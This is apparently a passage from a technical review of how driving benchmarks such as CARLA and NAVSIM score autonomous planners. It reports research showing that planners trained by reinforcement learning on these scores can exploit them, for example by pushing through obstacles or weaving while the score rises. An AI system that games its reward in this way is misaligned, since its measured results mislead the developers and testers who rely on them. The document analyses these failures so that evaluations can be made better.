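Suppose parked cars block the road halfway along the route. Under CARLA's version 2.1, an agent that stops there scores 50. An agent that pushes past with one vehicle collision and finishes the route scores 100 / 1.7 = 58.8. The stopped agent's score falls to 35.7 if CARLA also penalises it for being stuck in a scenario for four minutes.

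More generally, let b be the share of the route before the blockage and s the total of the penalty coefficients that the agent has already collected. Pushing past with one vehicle collision scores higher when

b < (1 + s) / (1.7 + s)

An agent with a clean record scores higher by hitting one vehicle and finishing the route than by stopping at a blockage anywhere in the first 59% of it. After one earlier collision with a vehicle, the same is true for the first 71%, because each further collision lowers the score by less than the one before. But an agent with a clean record that hits two cars on its way through scores 41.7, which is less than the 50 it would get for stopping halfway.

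### The narrowing corridor

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, built this situation in CARLA. Two Dodge Chargers stand on opposite shoulders of the road, and the corridor between them has one of 12 widths, from 3.64 metres down to zero. The ego vehicle is 1.84 metres wide. To allow for mirrors and a safety margin, they count a corridor as passable if it is at least 2.30 metres wide, which makes eight of the widths passable and four blocked. Each agent drove every width three times, with different random traffic each time.

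The table gives mean driving scores for six learned agents and PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert, and shows what happened in the 12 runs on blocked widths.

| Agent | Score, passable widths | Score, blocked widths | Score, all widths | Stops | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 75.5 | 52.2 | 67.8 | 0 | 12 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 86.7 | 44.0 | 72.5 | 3 | 6 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.1 | 40.6 | 65.6 | 12 | 0 |
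| HiP-AD | 87.7 | 39.2 | 71.5 | 11 | 1 |
| TransFuser v6 | 76.9 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 12 | 0 |
| PDM-Lite | 69.9 | 37.8 | 59.2 | 12 | 0 |
| BridgeDrive | 76.0 | 36.1 | 62.7 | 0 | 12 |

On the blocked widths, SimLingo never stopped, hit a parked car every time and got the highest score. The three agents that always stopped scored between 37.8 and 40.6. On the corridors that a car can get through, SimLingo scored lower than both TransFuser agents. Over all 12 widths it ranks above them, entirely because of the runs in which it drove into parked cars.

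BridgeDrive also made contact in all 12 blocked runs, yet it scored less than every agent that stopped, so the driving score doesn't reward every collision of this kind. The likely explanation is the number of contacts. Bulat and colleagues ran one variant several times with the same traffic and got two different scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The second is 0.6 times the first, which matches the factor for one vehicle collision in CARLA's older, multiplied penalty. If the benchmark uses that formula, an agent that pushes through scores roughly 54 with one collision and 32 with two, while an agent that stops scores about 40. SimLingo's average is close to the figure for one collision, and BridgeDrive's is nearer the figure for two. BridgeDrive pushed one parked car as far as 55 metres, which left plenty of time for another contact.

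On this reading, BridgeDrive lost points for pushing through clumsily and would have scored higher with a neater collision. In one run on the fully closed corridor, it continued past the blockage and scored 54.5, while TransFuser v6, with the same traffic seed, stopped and scored 39.1.

PlanT 2.0's second place also needs a qualification, because in three of its blocked runs it drove through the 2.07-metre corridor, which is wider than the car, without touching anything. If those runs scored about 90, as clean passes tend to, the other nine averaged only about 29.

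### Deciding to go and getting through

Bulat and colleagues argue that a driving score mixes up whether the agent attempts a manoeuvre with whether it completes it without contact. They therefore draw two curves for each agent. The commitment curve gives the probability that the agent attempts the passage at each width, and the competence curve gives the probability that it passes cleanly. The agent's boundary on each curve is the width at which the curve crosses one half. They call the two curves, their boundaries and the margins of error a failure-boundary profile. The next table gives the boundaries.

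| Agent | Attempts the corridor from | Passes cleanly from |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 3.14 m | 3.14 m |
| TransFuser v6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m |
| TransFuser++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m |
| BridgeDrive | every width | 2.90 m |
| SimLingo | every width | 3.38 m |

The dangerous widths are those that the agent attempts but can't pass cleanly. TransFuser v6 has almost none, while for SimLingo they include everything below 3.38 metres. PDM-Lite is safe but overcautious, and refuses gaps 80 centimetres wider than the passable minimum. With only three runs at each width, small differences between agents are weak evidence. For example, the 95% interval for TransFuser v6's commitment boundary, 2.59 to 3.06 metres, contains the estimate for TransFuser++.

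These boundaries are also specific to one obstacle. In another set of scenarios, where a vending machine and two street barriers form the corridor, SimLingo gets through the narrowest gap of any agent (2.44 metres), while HiP-AD, the best camera-driven agent between the parked cars, needs the widest gap.

To turn the curves into a ranking, Bulat and colleagues define decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of passable runs with a clean pass + share of blocked runs with a stop)

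Decision accuracy removes the advantage of forcing a way through. An agent that never stops scores at most 0.5, which is what an agent that always stops scores, and it scores less for every passable gap in which it hits something.

They average it over the parked-car corridor and two sets of left turns across oncoming traffic. One set varies the speed of the oncoming cars, and the other varies their spacing. In the turns, the right decision depends on the measured gap between cars. A gap is usable if it leaves enough time to cross from a standstill, which takes about two seconds, with a margin of half a second. The agent should wait if even a car that is already rolling could not cross with the same margin.

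| Agent | Driving score | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 79.8 | 0.74 |
| TransFuser v6 | 75.5 | 0.60 |
| PlanT 2.0 (best of three versions) | 72.6 | 0.56 |
| TransFuser++ | 59.5 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 |
| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 |

Both scores put the same three agents on top, in the same order. Below them, BridgeDrive is fourth on driving score and last on decision accuracy, and TransFuser++ is the reverse. Part of the ranking depends on the thresholds Bulat and colleagues chose. They varied the half-second margin from zero to one second and separately counted the 2.07-metre corridor as passable. PDM-Lite and TransFuser v6 stayed on top and SimLingo and BridgeDrive stayed at the bottom, but the agents in between changed places.

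An agent that stops for a closed road may still turn left in front of a moving car. TransFuser++ stopped at every blocked corridor and HiP-AD at all but one, but neither waited at any of the 29 left turns where the gap was too short. TransFuser v6 waited at 6 of these turns, BridgeDrive at 3 and PDM-Lite at 13.

### Where decision accuracy falls short

Decision accuracy does not rank a car that refuses a passable gap above one that crashes into it. Both score zero, although the refusal delays the passengers and the crash damages the car.

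In another set of Bulat and colleagues' scenarios, a vending machine sticks out into the lane but always leaves room to pass. PDM-Lite hit it in all 36 runs. TransFuser++ passed cleanly 8 times, stopped short of the machine 25 times and made contact 3 times. Driving score again ranks the agent with more collisions higher, with 63.5 for PDM-Lite and 50.8 for TransFuser++. Decision accuracy excludes this set because the set has no blocked variants. Its rule for passable gaps would put TransFuser++ ahead for the 8 clean passes but give it no credit for the 25 stops.

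The weakness matters more in the same paper's tests of a warehouse robot in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator. The robot has to pass through gaps in an aisle, some of them too narrow, while a neighbouring aisle stays open. Its navigation software, X-Mobility, had a decision accuracy of 0.34. Bulat and colleagues then trained it further on demonstrations from two of the three obstacle types, and the average rose to 0.50. The new version passed every passable gap cleanly but no longer stopped at any blocked one.

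The change was largest with stacked cartons, which the extra training had not included. Before that training, the robot stopped in all 15 runs with blocked gaps but got through in only 11 of the 35 runs with passable ones. Afterwards, it got through in all 35 runs with passable gaps but hit the cartons in all 15 runs with blocked ones. A developer who looked only at the average over the three obstacles would have installed the new version. Bulat and colleagues therefore advise reading the two halves of the score separately.

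### Scores that reward too much caution

A formula can also give too high a score to agents that do little. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that nuPlan's metrics reward conservative driving. A planner that avoids collisions and stays on the road may score better than one that tries to drive as people do.

nuPlan's weights explain how. After the gates, the closed-loop score is an average in which time to collision and progress each have a weight of 5, the speed limit 4 and comfort 2. A car that covers only half the human driver's distance, and does everything else perfectly, loses 2.5 of the 16 points and scores 84. A car that covers the full distance but briefly gets too close to another vehicle scores 69. The progress gate catches a car that hardly moves, but not one that dawdles.

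Karnchanachari and colleagues' results are consistent with this but don't isolate it. Their study compared UrbanDriver, a neural network that learned to imitate human drivers, with a simple rule-based planner that follows the centre of the lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. UrbanDriver's plans were much closer to what people did, with an open-loop score of 0.90 against 0.30. In closed-loop tests with reactive traffic, the rule-based planner scored higher, 0.76 to 0.67. Some of its lead may come from the simulated traffic, which follows nearly the same rules as the planner. The rule-based planner also scored higher with recorded traffic, 0.73 to 0.68, but UrbanDriver's small errors accumulate in a closed loop, and that alone could explain the gap. In lane changes, where following the vehicle ahead is not enough, UrbanDriver scored higher, 0.81 to 0.61.

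EPDMS, the extended NAVSIM score, can also penalise good driving. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) found that trained human drivers score only 0.87 each for progress and lane keeping on the standard test set. The progress subscore compares them with a rule-based planner that can't account for the reasons a person might slow down. The lane-keeping subscore falls to zero if the car is more than half a metre off centre for over two seconds, even if the driver is giving a stopped lorry room. Whether a slow or off-centre car is driving well depends on the scene, so several groups have compared scores directly with human judgement.

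### Do people agree with the scores?

Formulas rank drivers much as people do when some drivers are plainly better than others. *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Gao, Paulissen and colleagues, 2021) tested QED, a score that covers lane position, weaving, speed and collisions, on 30 drivers in six simulated towns. In easy comparisons, QED's order had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the human evaluators' order, where 1 means an identical order. The evaluators' correlation with one another was 0.95. In hard comparisons, the correlation fell to 0.74 between QED and the evaluators, and to 0.70 among the evaluators.

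Human judgement is unreliable for comparing driving of similar quality, because people disagree with each other. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose researchers developed QED, explains that people easily recognise bad driving but have no training in weighing one kind against another, such as weaving against speeding. Measures of driving quality also differ in how well they match people's impressions of self-driving cars. *Quality Metrics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) collected 126 measures from the literature and kept the 26 that matched best.

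Song and colleagues searched NAVSIM for harder cases, in which EPDMS penalizes the human driver, and paired each human trajectory with an artificial alternative. An annotator chose the better trajectory in each of 1,166 test pairs. EPDMS matched the annotator's choice in 41.4% of them, below the 50% expected by chance.

That figure is weak evidence of how EPDMS performs in ordinary driving, because Song and colleagues selected scenes where they expected it to fail. In 503 of the pairs, the two trajectories differ only in progress, so EPDMS always scores the faster one higher. The annotator preferred the slower, human trajectory in 304 of those pairs.

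Song and colleagues also trained a judge, called DriveCritic, from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. It agreed with the annotator in 76.0% of the test pairs, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5 without this training. But the annotator preferred the human trajectory in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78.2%, so a rule that always picked the human trajectory would have beaten DriveCritic. That rule can't be used to compare two self-driving agents, but it is a fairer baseline for the 76.0% than a coin toss.

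The labels have weaknesses too. The only human annotator was the paper's main author, so the test measures agreement with one expert. GPT-5 labeled the training pairs that differed only in progress. It had matched the author's choices in 82% of comparable test pairs, so DriveCritic may have learned some of GPT-5's mistakes as if they were human preferences. DriveCritic's verdict also changed in 18% of the pairs when Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two trajectories.

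### A model that chooses the rules

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the model only to select which of seven rules should apply to a scene, and ordinary code then calculates the score. If a lorry blocks the lane, for example, the model can switch off the lane-keeping rule so that the car doesn't lose points for going round it.

Human annotators labelled 33,577 two-second stretches of driving as reasonable or unreasonable. Sun and colleagues measured how often a score was higher for a reasonable stretch than for an unreasonable one, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On 1,083 test samples, DriveJudge reached 78.9% and EPDMS 57.7%. The samples come from scenes where human drivers do badly under fixed rules, so the gap would probably be smaller in everyday traffic.

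Sun and colleagues report 82.8% agreement for DriveJudge, 76.3% for DriveCritic and 56.5% for EPDMS on Song and colleagues' pairs. They first removed 304 of the 1,166 pairs as too ambiguous. Their typical example is a pair in which one car creeps forward while the other stays still.

Sun and colleagues' own figures suggest that this filter removed only pairs in which the annotator preferred the human trajectory. They also tested a measure that picks whichever trajectory is closer to the human one. Since one trajectory in each pair is the human one, this measure always picks it, and it agreed with the annotator in 608 (70.53%) of the remaining 862 pairs. In the full set, the annotator preferred the human in 912 pairs, which is 304 more, so all 304 removed pairs must have been of that kind. The full set also had exactly 304 pairs that differed only in progress and in which the annotator preferred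 the slower human driver. Sun and colleagues seem to have removed exactly these pairs, which would explain why EPDMS rose from 41.4% to 56.5% with no change to its formula.

The two papers also disagree about who wrote the test labels, although they share authors. Sun and colleagues say GPT-4 annotated the pairs and people verified them, while Song and colleagues say their main author annotated the whole test set. The second account is more detailed and comes from the people who made the labels. If a model wrote the labels, a high agreement rate would partly measure how similar two models are.

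DriveJudge could also bring back the fault that gates are meant to prevent. When the model switches off a rule, the corresponding factor in the score becomes 1. If it wrongly switched off the collision rule, a collision would not lower the score. The model is instructed to treat this rule as critical whenever other road users or obstacles are visible. But in its training labels, any low-scoring rule counts as irrelevant if the annotator found the driving reasonable, with no exception for collisions.

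Choosing between EPDMS and DriveJudge has so far made little difference to how planners rank. Sun and colleagues scored eight planners with both on NAVSIM's standard test set. The two rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent planners, whose DriveJudge scores were 0.001 apart.

None of these pairs involves a choice between a collision and a stop. Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) come closer to that choice in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*. They showed 21 people seven pairs of trajectories from above and compared the votes with a formula that puts safety first, then distance from the target, then path length. The formula matched 124 of 146 votes (84.9%). Seven of 20 people chose a trajectory that hits a cyclist, probably because the cyclist was hard to see in the simplified view.

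The formula matched as many votes when Pohl and colleagues put distance from the target ahead of safety. In all seven pairs, the safer car ended up at least as close to its target as the other car, so the votes can't show whether people would rank a car that stops at a closed corridor above one that scrapes through it.

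## What happens when agents are trained on the score

Many developers now train planners on the formula that will later rank them. Yang and colleagues list PDMS and EPDMS among the formulas used directly as rewards. A planner trained this way gets better at whatever the formula measures, which may or may not make it a better driver.

Training usually starts with imitation learning, in which the planner learns to reproduce recorded human drives. Reinforcement learning follows. The planner proposes several trajectories for one scene, a program computes the reward for each, and training makes the better ones more likely. In a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, as *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes it, trajectory i gets the weight

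A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

Here r_i is the trajectory's reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Two trajectories with the same PDMS get the same weight, even if one is smooth and the other swerves.

### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the law to Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when policymakers used them for control. Strathern later gave the law its general wording.

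A definition by Skalse and colleagues, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* repeats, makes the idea precise. Let J(π) be an agent's expected score, as before, and let J*(π) be how well it really drives. The score is hackable relative to a set of agents if the set contains two agents, π and π′, for which

J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′)

Whether a score ranks agents correctly depends on which agents are being ranked. Suppose ten planners have learned by imitation and all keep to their own side of the road. A score that ignores the direction of travel can still put them in the right order. Reinforcement learning on that score could then produce an eleventh planner that scores highest by cutting corners through the oncoming lane, even though it drives worse than the others.

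The harm from training agents on the score depends on how the score goes wrong. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results for a score that equals true quality plus an error. Picking ever higher scores keeps finding better agents if extreme quality is more common than extreme errors. If extreme errors are more common, it eventually stops helping and can lead to choosing worse agents.

Searching harder for a high predicted score can lead to worse trajectories. Many planners generate a set of candidate trajectories and use a neural network, trained to predict the benchmark score, to pick one. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, instead searched for new trajectories with the highest predicted score. Scorers trained on a fixed list of trajectories were accurate on that list, but searching with them gave worse results than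 not searching. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveTTO*, enlarged the candidate sets of six planners. The best available trajectory improved, but a single scorer picked worse ones than before.

### Three places where a difference can vanish

The most detailed study of PDMS as a target is by Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*. They break the scoring of a plan into steps. The planner requests a motion by returning eight positions, half a second apart. A controller and a simple model of a car carry out the request. The evaluator measures the executed motion, converts each measurement into a subscore and combines the subscores into the total:

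score = aggregate(subscores(measurements(execution(plan))))

A difference between two plans doesn't affect the total score if the formula leaves it out, if both plans fall on the same side of a threshold, or if the controller removes it before it is measured.

PDMS does not measure driving direction. To test this, Zhu and colleagues took trajectories that followed the correct lane and shifted them sideways by up to 3.5 metres at the same speed. They kept 42 pairs in which both versions stayed on the road, avoided collisions, made nearly equal progress and had identical scores for time to collision and comfort. The shifted cars drove an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic. Their PDMS differed from that of the correct cars by an average of 0.000019 on a scale from 0 to 1. With direction as a gate, as in EPDMS, the shifted cars would have lost 0.797.

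The comfort subscore checks only whether a ride stays within fixed limits, and it failed in 410 of 291,504 evaluations (0.14%). One of its six checks can never fail, because the simulated car has no lateral acceleration. The other limits are loose. Two versions of the planner DiffusionDrive and human drivers used only about a third of the permitted range on average, even at the most demanding moment of a scene. A gentle ride and one nearly three times as rough can therefore get the same comfort subscore in PDMS.

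Such thresholds produce many ties. DiffusionDrive v2 considers 800 candidate trajectories per scene, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes several of them shared the highest PDMS. On average, about 147 candidates tied for first place, and some swerved far more than others.

The controller smooths out differences between plans before the evaluator scores them. Zhu and colleagues used a linear quadratic regulator, which steers the car towards the plan while limiting how hard it corrects. If the planned positions zigzag, the car follows a smoother line, and the evaluator scores that line. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in plans from ReCogDrive-2B rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s². In the executed motion, the peak along the car's direction of travel rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

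Zhu and colleagues also edited DiffusionDrive v2's plans directly, replacing each intermediate position with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This smoothing removed 70–74% of the erratic changes in heading but changed the mean PDMS by less than 0.01. In one scene, a visibly weaving plan from DiffusionDrive v2 scored 0.979, while the human driver scored 0.878.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

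Training on a score that doesn't reward direction or smoothness won't necessarily make either worse. To check, Zhu and colleagues compared published planners on NAVSIM's standard test set before and after reinforcement learning.

The table adds two measures that the score does not use. Heading jitter adds up how abruptly the planned direction changes from one segment to the next, so it is zero for a straight line or a steady curve. Smoothing displacement is the farthest that the averaging described above moves any planned point. Lower is better for both.

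| Planner | PDMS | Direction compliance | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) | Smoothing displacement (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.105 → 0.288 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.109 → 0.281 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.116 → 0.212 |
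| DiffusionDrive v1 → v2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.103 → 0.387 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.157 → 0.126 |

ReCogDrive-2B's PDMS rose by 0.042, but its direction compliance and lane keeping fell and its heading jitter more than tripled. DiffusionDrive and the larger ReCogDrive-8B changed in the same way. Qwen-Drive's fall in direction compliance is small enough to be due to chance.

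NoRD is the counterexample. Its score rose the most, and nearly every other measure improved too. But it started so far behind that even after reinforcement learning, it scores lower and has more heading jitter than the other four planners did before theirs. A weak planner can probably gain a lot by fixing obvious mistakes such as leaving the road, which improves the driving as well as the score. NoRD also picks its plans from a fixed list based on human trajectories, which may have kept it from learning erratic ones.

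Subscores can also mislead. NoRD's progress subscore rose by 0.091 even though its plans became slower and shorter, because it failed gates in fewer scenes. PDMS gives no credit for progress in a scene where the planner fails a gate, and NoRD's share of scenes without such a failure rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Within those scenes, progress hardly changed (0.846 before and 0.847 after).

Some of the deterioration that a score hides is too small to matter to passengers. Zhu and colleagues also tested Plan-R1, a planner trained with a reward similar to nuPlan's closed-loop score. With recorded traffic, reinforcement learning raised its score from 0.855 to 0.889 and made it leave the road less often. But its peak longitudinal jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, rose from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³. Few passengers would notice this increase, because the comfort limit is 4.13 m/s³.

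### One planner, two ways of carrying out its plans

The PDMS results above come from single four-second plans. To see whether the gains last when a planner keeps driving, Zhu and colleagues ran five planners in the simulator from *World Engine* (2026), which renders new camera images as the car moves. The test used 288 scenes, chosen because another planner had failed in them. Each run lasted four seconds, with recorded traffic and a new plan every half second.

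They carried out the plans in two ways. In one, the controller drove a simulated car towards the plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car at its planned position for half a second later, at the speed the plan implied. Everything else stayed the same. The fifth planner, DrivoR, had no further training. Its "after" column shows its results with TOAD, the search procedure of Xu and colleagues, added.

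| Planner | Controller, before | Controller, after | Playback, before | Playback, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR, then with TOAD | 0.843 | 0.916 | 0.761 | 0.854 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 | 0.834 | 0.787 | 0.398 |
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 | 0.798 | 0.688 | 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 | 0.786 | 0.690 | 0.490 |
| NoRD | 0.462 | 0.648 | 0.516 | 0.672 |

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Drive's PDMS by 0.136 with the controller but lowered it by 0.388 with playback. Both ReCogDrive planners' scores also rose with the controller and fell with playback, while NoRD's and TOAD's rose with both.

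The effect on the ranking is even larger. Before optimisation, the controller and playback gave nearly the same order, with only DrivoR and Qwen-Drive swapping places at the top. Afterwards, TOAD came first under both, but the order of the other four was reversed. Qwen-Drive ranked second with the controller and last with playback, and NoRD did the reverse. A tester who had checked only the imitation-trained planners would have concluded that how plans were carried out hardly mattered.

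Qwen-Drive's speed suggests what went wrong. In an earlier set of playback runs, 82.6% of its plans after reinforcement learning called for slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But the simulator requested a new plan after half a second, and the new plan usually started at a higher speed than the old one had set for that moment. In one scene the car sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road. Across the 288 scenes, these upward revisions averaged 2.17 m/s with playback and 0.58 m/s with the controller.

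### What the reversal says about the cause

Each planner's first plan was identical under both methods, so the reversal must come from how the simulator carried out the plans and what the planner observed as a result. A single plan isn't enough to cause it. When Zhu and colleagues kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole run, its score after training differed by only 0.005 between the two methods, which could be chance. Artificial camera images alone probably don't explain the reversal either, because at the recorded positions they lowered the scores before and after training by similar amounts.

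Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen-Drive's plans became easier to follow after reinforcement learning, with the largest gap between planned and executed path shrinking from 0.61 to 0.56 metres. This is evidence against a simple version of the idea that training taught the planners to exploit the controller by requesting extreme motions that it would moderate. The controller may still have suppressed variations that did damage under playback, but the researchers did not isolate which ones. They also cannot say whether NoRD's fixed list or TOAD's penalties protected those planners, because they did not test either planner without them.

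Playback is unrealistic in that it moves the car straight to its planned position, whereas a real car has a controller. One could defend the PDMS gains on these grounds, and Zhu and colleagues accept that a controller which makes a planner work well is not a fault in the benchmark. But a real car won't have the benchmark's controller, so the results are a good reason to repeat the comparison with the controller that the finished car will use, particularly for planners trained with reinforcement learning.

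### Other gains that were not better driving

Some planners now score higher than human drivers on PDMS. Xu and colleagues list a human score of 0.948. Rao and colleagues reach 0.955 by searching for better trajectories, and 0.949 using a simpler version of the search with DrivoR. The simpler version does worse than the human drivers on collisions (0.990), staying on the road (0.994) and time to collision (0.969); the human drivers score 1.000 on each. It scores higher overall because its progress subscore is 0.920, against 0.875 for the human drivers.

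When the score is averaged over scenes, extra progress in some scenes can make up for collisions in others. The human drivers have an advantage on collisions because the recorded traffic was reacting to them.

Search can also produce plans with no margin for error. In one scene, Rao and colleagues moved the requested end point by five centimetres, and PDMS fell from 1 to 0. A real car could easily miss its planned position by that much.

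Some developers look for loopholes in the score before training starts. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on a Waymo benchmark in which people have rated up to three trajectories per scene. The score depends on how close the planner comes to a rated trajectory after three and five seconds. Lu's team saw that a planner could exploit this by drifting anywhere between those two moments, or by learning to aim for whichever highly rated trajectory was easiest to match. They therefore trained on a modified reward that checks every second and averages over the rated trajectories, and kept the original score for the final test.

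The planner's score rose from 7.70 to 8.21 on scenes it had not trained on. Variants that practised only one kind of manoeuvre in each scene peaked at a lower score, then got worse with further training. A developer who stops at a fixed number of training steps could miss the best version.

### When training on rewards does improve driving

*World Engine* provides the strongest evidence for such training. Its planner first learned from ordinary recordings. The team then found recorded scenes in which it crashed or left the road, rebuilt them as interactive simulations, and trained the planner there with rewards for safety, comfort and progress. The next table compares this method with two simpler ones. Success means the car went four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

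| Further training | PDMS, common scenes, open loop | Success, rare scenes, closed loop | Progress, rare scenes, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.856 | 73.7% | 0.467 |
| Common recordings | 0.877 | 69.6% | 0.510 |
| Replays of artificial rare scenes | 0.826 | 87.2% | 0.325 |
| Full World Engine method | 0.890 | 88.9% | 0.477 |

Training with common recordings raised the planner's open-loop score, but the planner failed more often in dangerous situations. Training with replays raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points but probably made the car too cautious, since it travelled a much shorter distance.

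The full method raised open-loop PDMS and success, and slightly increased progress. Some of the improvement may still come from caution, since average progress in successful runs fell from about 0.63 to 0.54, assuming failed runs count as zero progress, as they do in PDMS. Closed-loop PDMS on the rare scenes still rose from 0.610 to 0.701.

The same method also worked on Huawei's commercial driving system, which had already learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving. In simulated tests where another car cuts in, collisions of that kind fell by 45.5%. Collisions with moving road users also fell by 13.2% in 10,986 ordinary cases, so the planner had not become worse at everyday driving as it improved in emergencies. On about 200 kilometres of road in Shanghai, the old version needed one intervention and the new version needed none, but a difference of one event is much weaker evidence than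 the simulated results.

Unlike in most PDMS training, the planner in *World Engine* had to deal with the consequences of its own decisions. That may matter more than the exact reward. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result without rewarding a score. The researchers let a lane-keeping model that could barely turn at junctions drive in the AlpaSim simulator, then trained it on corrections for the situations it got itself into. Together with earlier training on recordings, this raised its share of successful turns from 19% to 76%. In two other simulators, where it had no training, the share rose from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%.

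### Adding rules and removing thresholds

When a score lacks a rule, the obvious fix is to add it, as EPDMS does. Zhu and colleagues scored the same trajectories again with EPDMS, and ReCogDrive-2B's gain shrank from 0.042 to 0.019. DiffusionDrive's gain shrank from 0.029 to 0.003, and the remaining 0.003 could be due to chance.

The full navhard test, which also checks recovery, was stricter still. NoRD gained 0.079. The two ReCogDrive planners lost 0.008 each and Qwen-Drive gained 0.003, but none of these three changes is distinguishable from zero. These three planners did badly on extended comfort, which compares successive plans. ReCogDrive-2B's extended comfort score on the original scenes fell from 0.764 to 0.329.

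EPDMS therefore reveals much of what training on PDMS hides, but that does not make it safe to train on. Replacing PDMS with EPDMS reduces the number of difficult scenes with several top-scoring candidates only from 274 to 269, which leaves many differences between candidates that would not affect training. Adding a rule to the score can still protect the behaviour it covers. When TOAD searched for a high score that included direction, direction compliance rose slightly, from 0.993 to 0.994 on the original scenes.

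Replacing the pass-or-fail comfort score with a continuous one helps less than one might expect. Zhu and colleagues tried three continuous versions on fixed trajectories, and DiffusionDrive v2 kept 65–98% of its original lead over v1. A continuous score still measures the car's motion after the controller has smoothed the plan, so it can't detect most of the weaving. This rescoring doesn't show whether training on such a score would produce smoother plans.

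Developers can also make the plans easier to carry out. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points out that a plan can score well even if a controller would have difficulty following it. Its method refines the planned trajectory first, and it won a closed-loop driving challenge on another simulator, HUGSIM.

### Hiding the test

Secret test routes prevent planners from memorising the answers. Curious-VLA, one of the planners that Lu and colleagues used for comparison, improved by 1.33 points on a set that included its training scenes, but by only 0.15 on scenes held back from training.

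Keeping test scenes secret does not close a loophole in a public scoring formula. CARLA's official routes were secret, but agents could still raise their scores by stopping early. NAVSIM also keeps its test recordings out of training. Gao and colleagues found that four planners with high NAVSIM scores planned 86–95% of its turns successfully but completed only 9–68% in closed-loop simulators, even under a more lenient rule. New scenes of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because NAVSIM starts planners only at or near positions that a human driver reached.

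Developers can also fit a planner to a benchmark without training on its scenes, by repeatedly choosing the version that scores best. In tests by Gao and colleagues, five planners had a "home" simulator that their developers had trained on or reported results for. They completed 64% of turns there on average and 36% on the other two simulators. Some weren't trained on scenes from their home simulator, but their developers may have chosen the design based on its score there. A hidden test protects against this only if entrants can't check their score often.

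### Limiting how far training can go, and checking what it changed

Several methods keep a planner close to its original behaviour. World Engine penalises departures from the original planner, and TOAD penalises trajectories that stray from the original proposal. After ten rounds of search, direction compliance was 0.931 with TOAD's penalties and final check, and 0.906 for the trajectory with the highest predicted score.

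However, rewarding an agent for staying close to a human path does not always prevent a reversal. Qwen-Drive's reward included a term for this, and Qwen-Drive had the largest reversal of all. Closeness is also a flawed target. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) argues that such a score measures similarity to one recorded human driver, which is different from driving well.

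Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting separate measurements of the requested and the executed motion alongside the score, and repeating the test with a different way of carrying out the plans. Their data suggest that smoothing displacement, which can be measured from the planned positions without a closed-loop simulator, could have given a warning. It rose by 0.10 to 0.18 metres in the three planners whose gains reversed, fell in NoRD and hardly changed with TOAD. Five planners are too few to establish a rule, and the measurement would lose much of its value as a warning if developers started training on it.

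## How the simulated world responds to the agent

Zhu and colleagues reversed a ranking of planners by changing only how the simulator carried out their plans. Changing how the rest of the simulated world behaves can also reverse a ranking. The largest such change is moving the same driving methods from an open-loop test, in which nothing responds to the agent, to a closed-loop test.

### Distance from a human driver's path

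For years, researchers ranked planners in open loop by displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. Many used nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) showed how little information a planner needs to do well on this measure. The paper's small network received 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. It had no camera or laser scanner, so it could not detect the road or anyone on it. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD-Base, the most accurate camera-based planner in the comparison.

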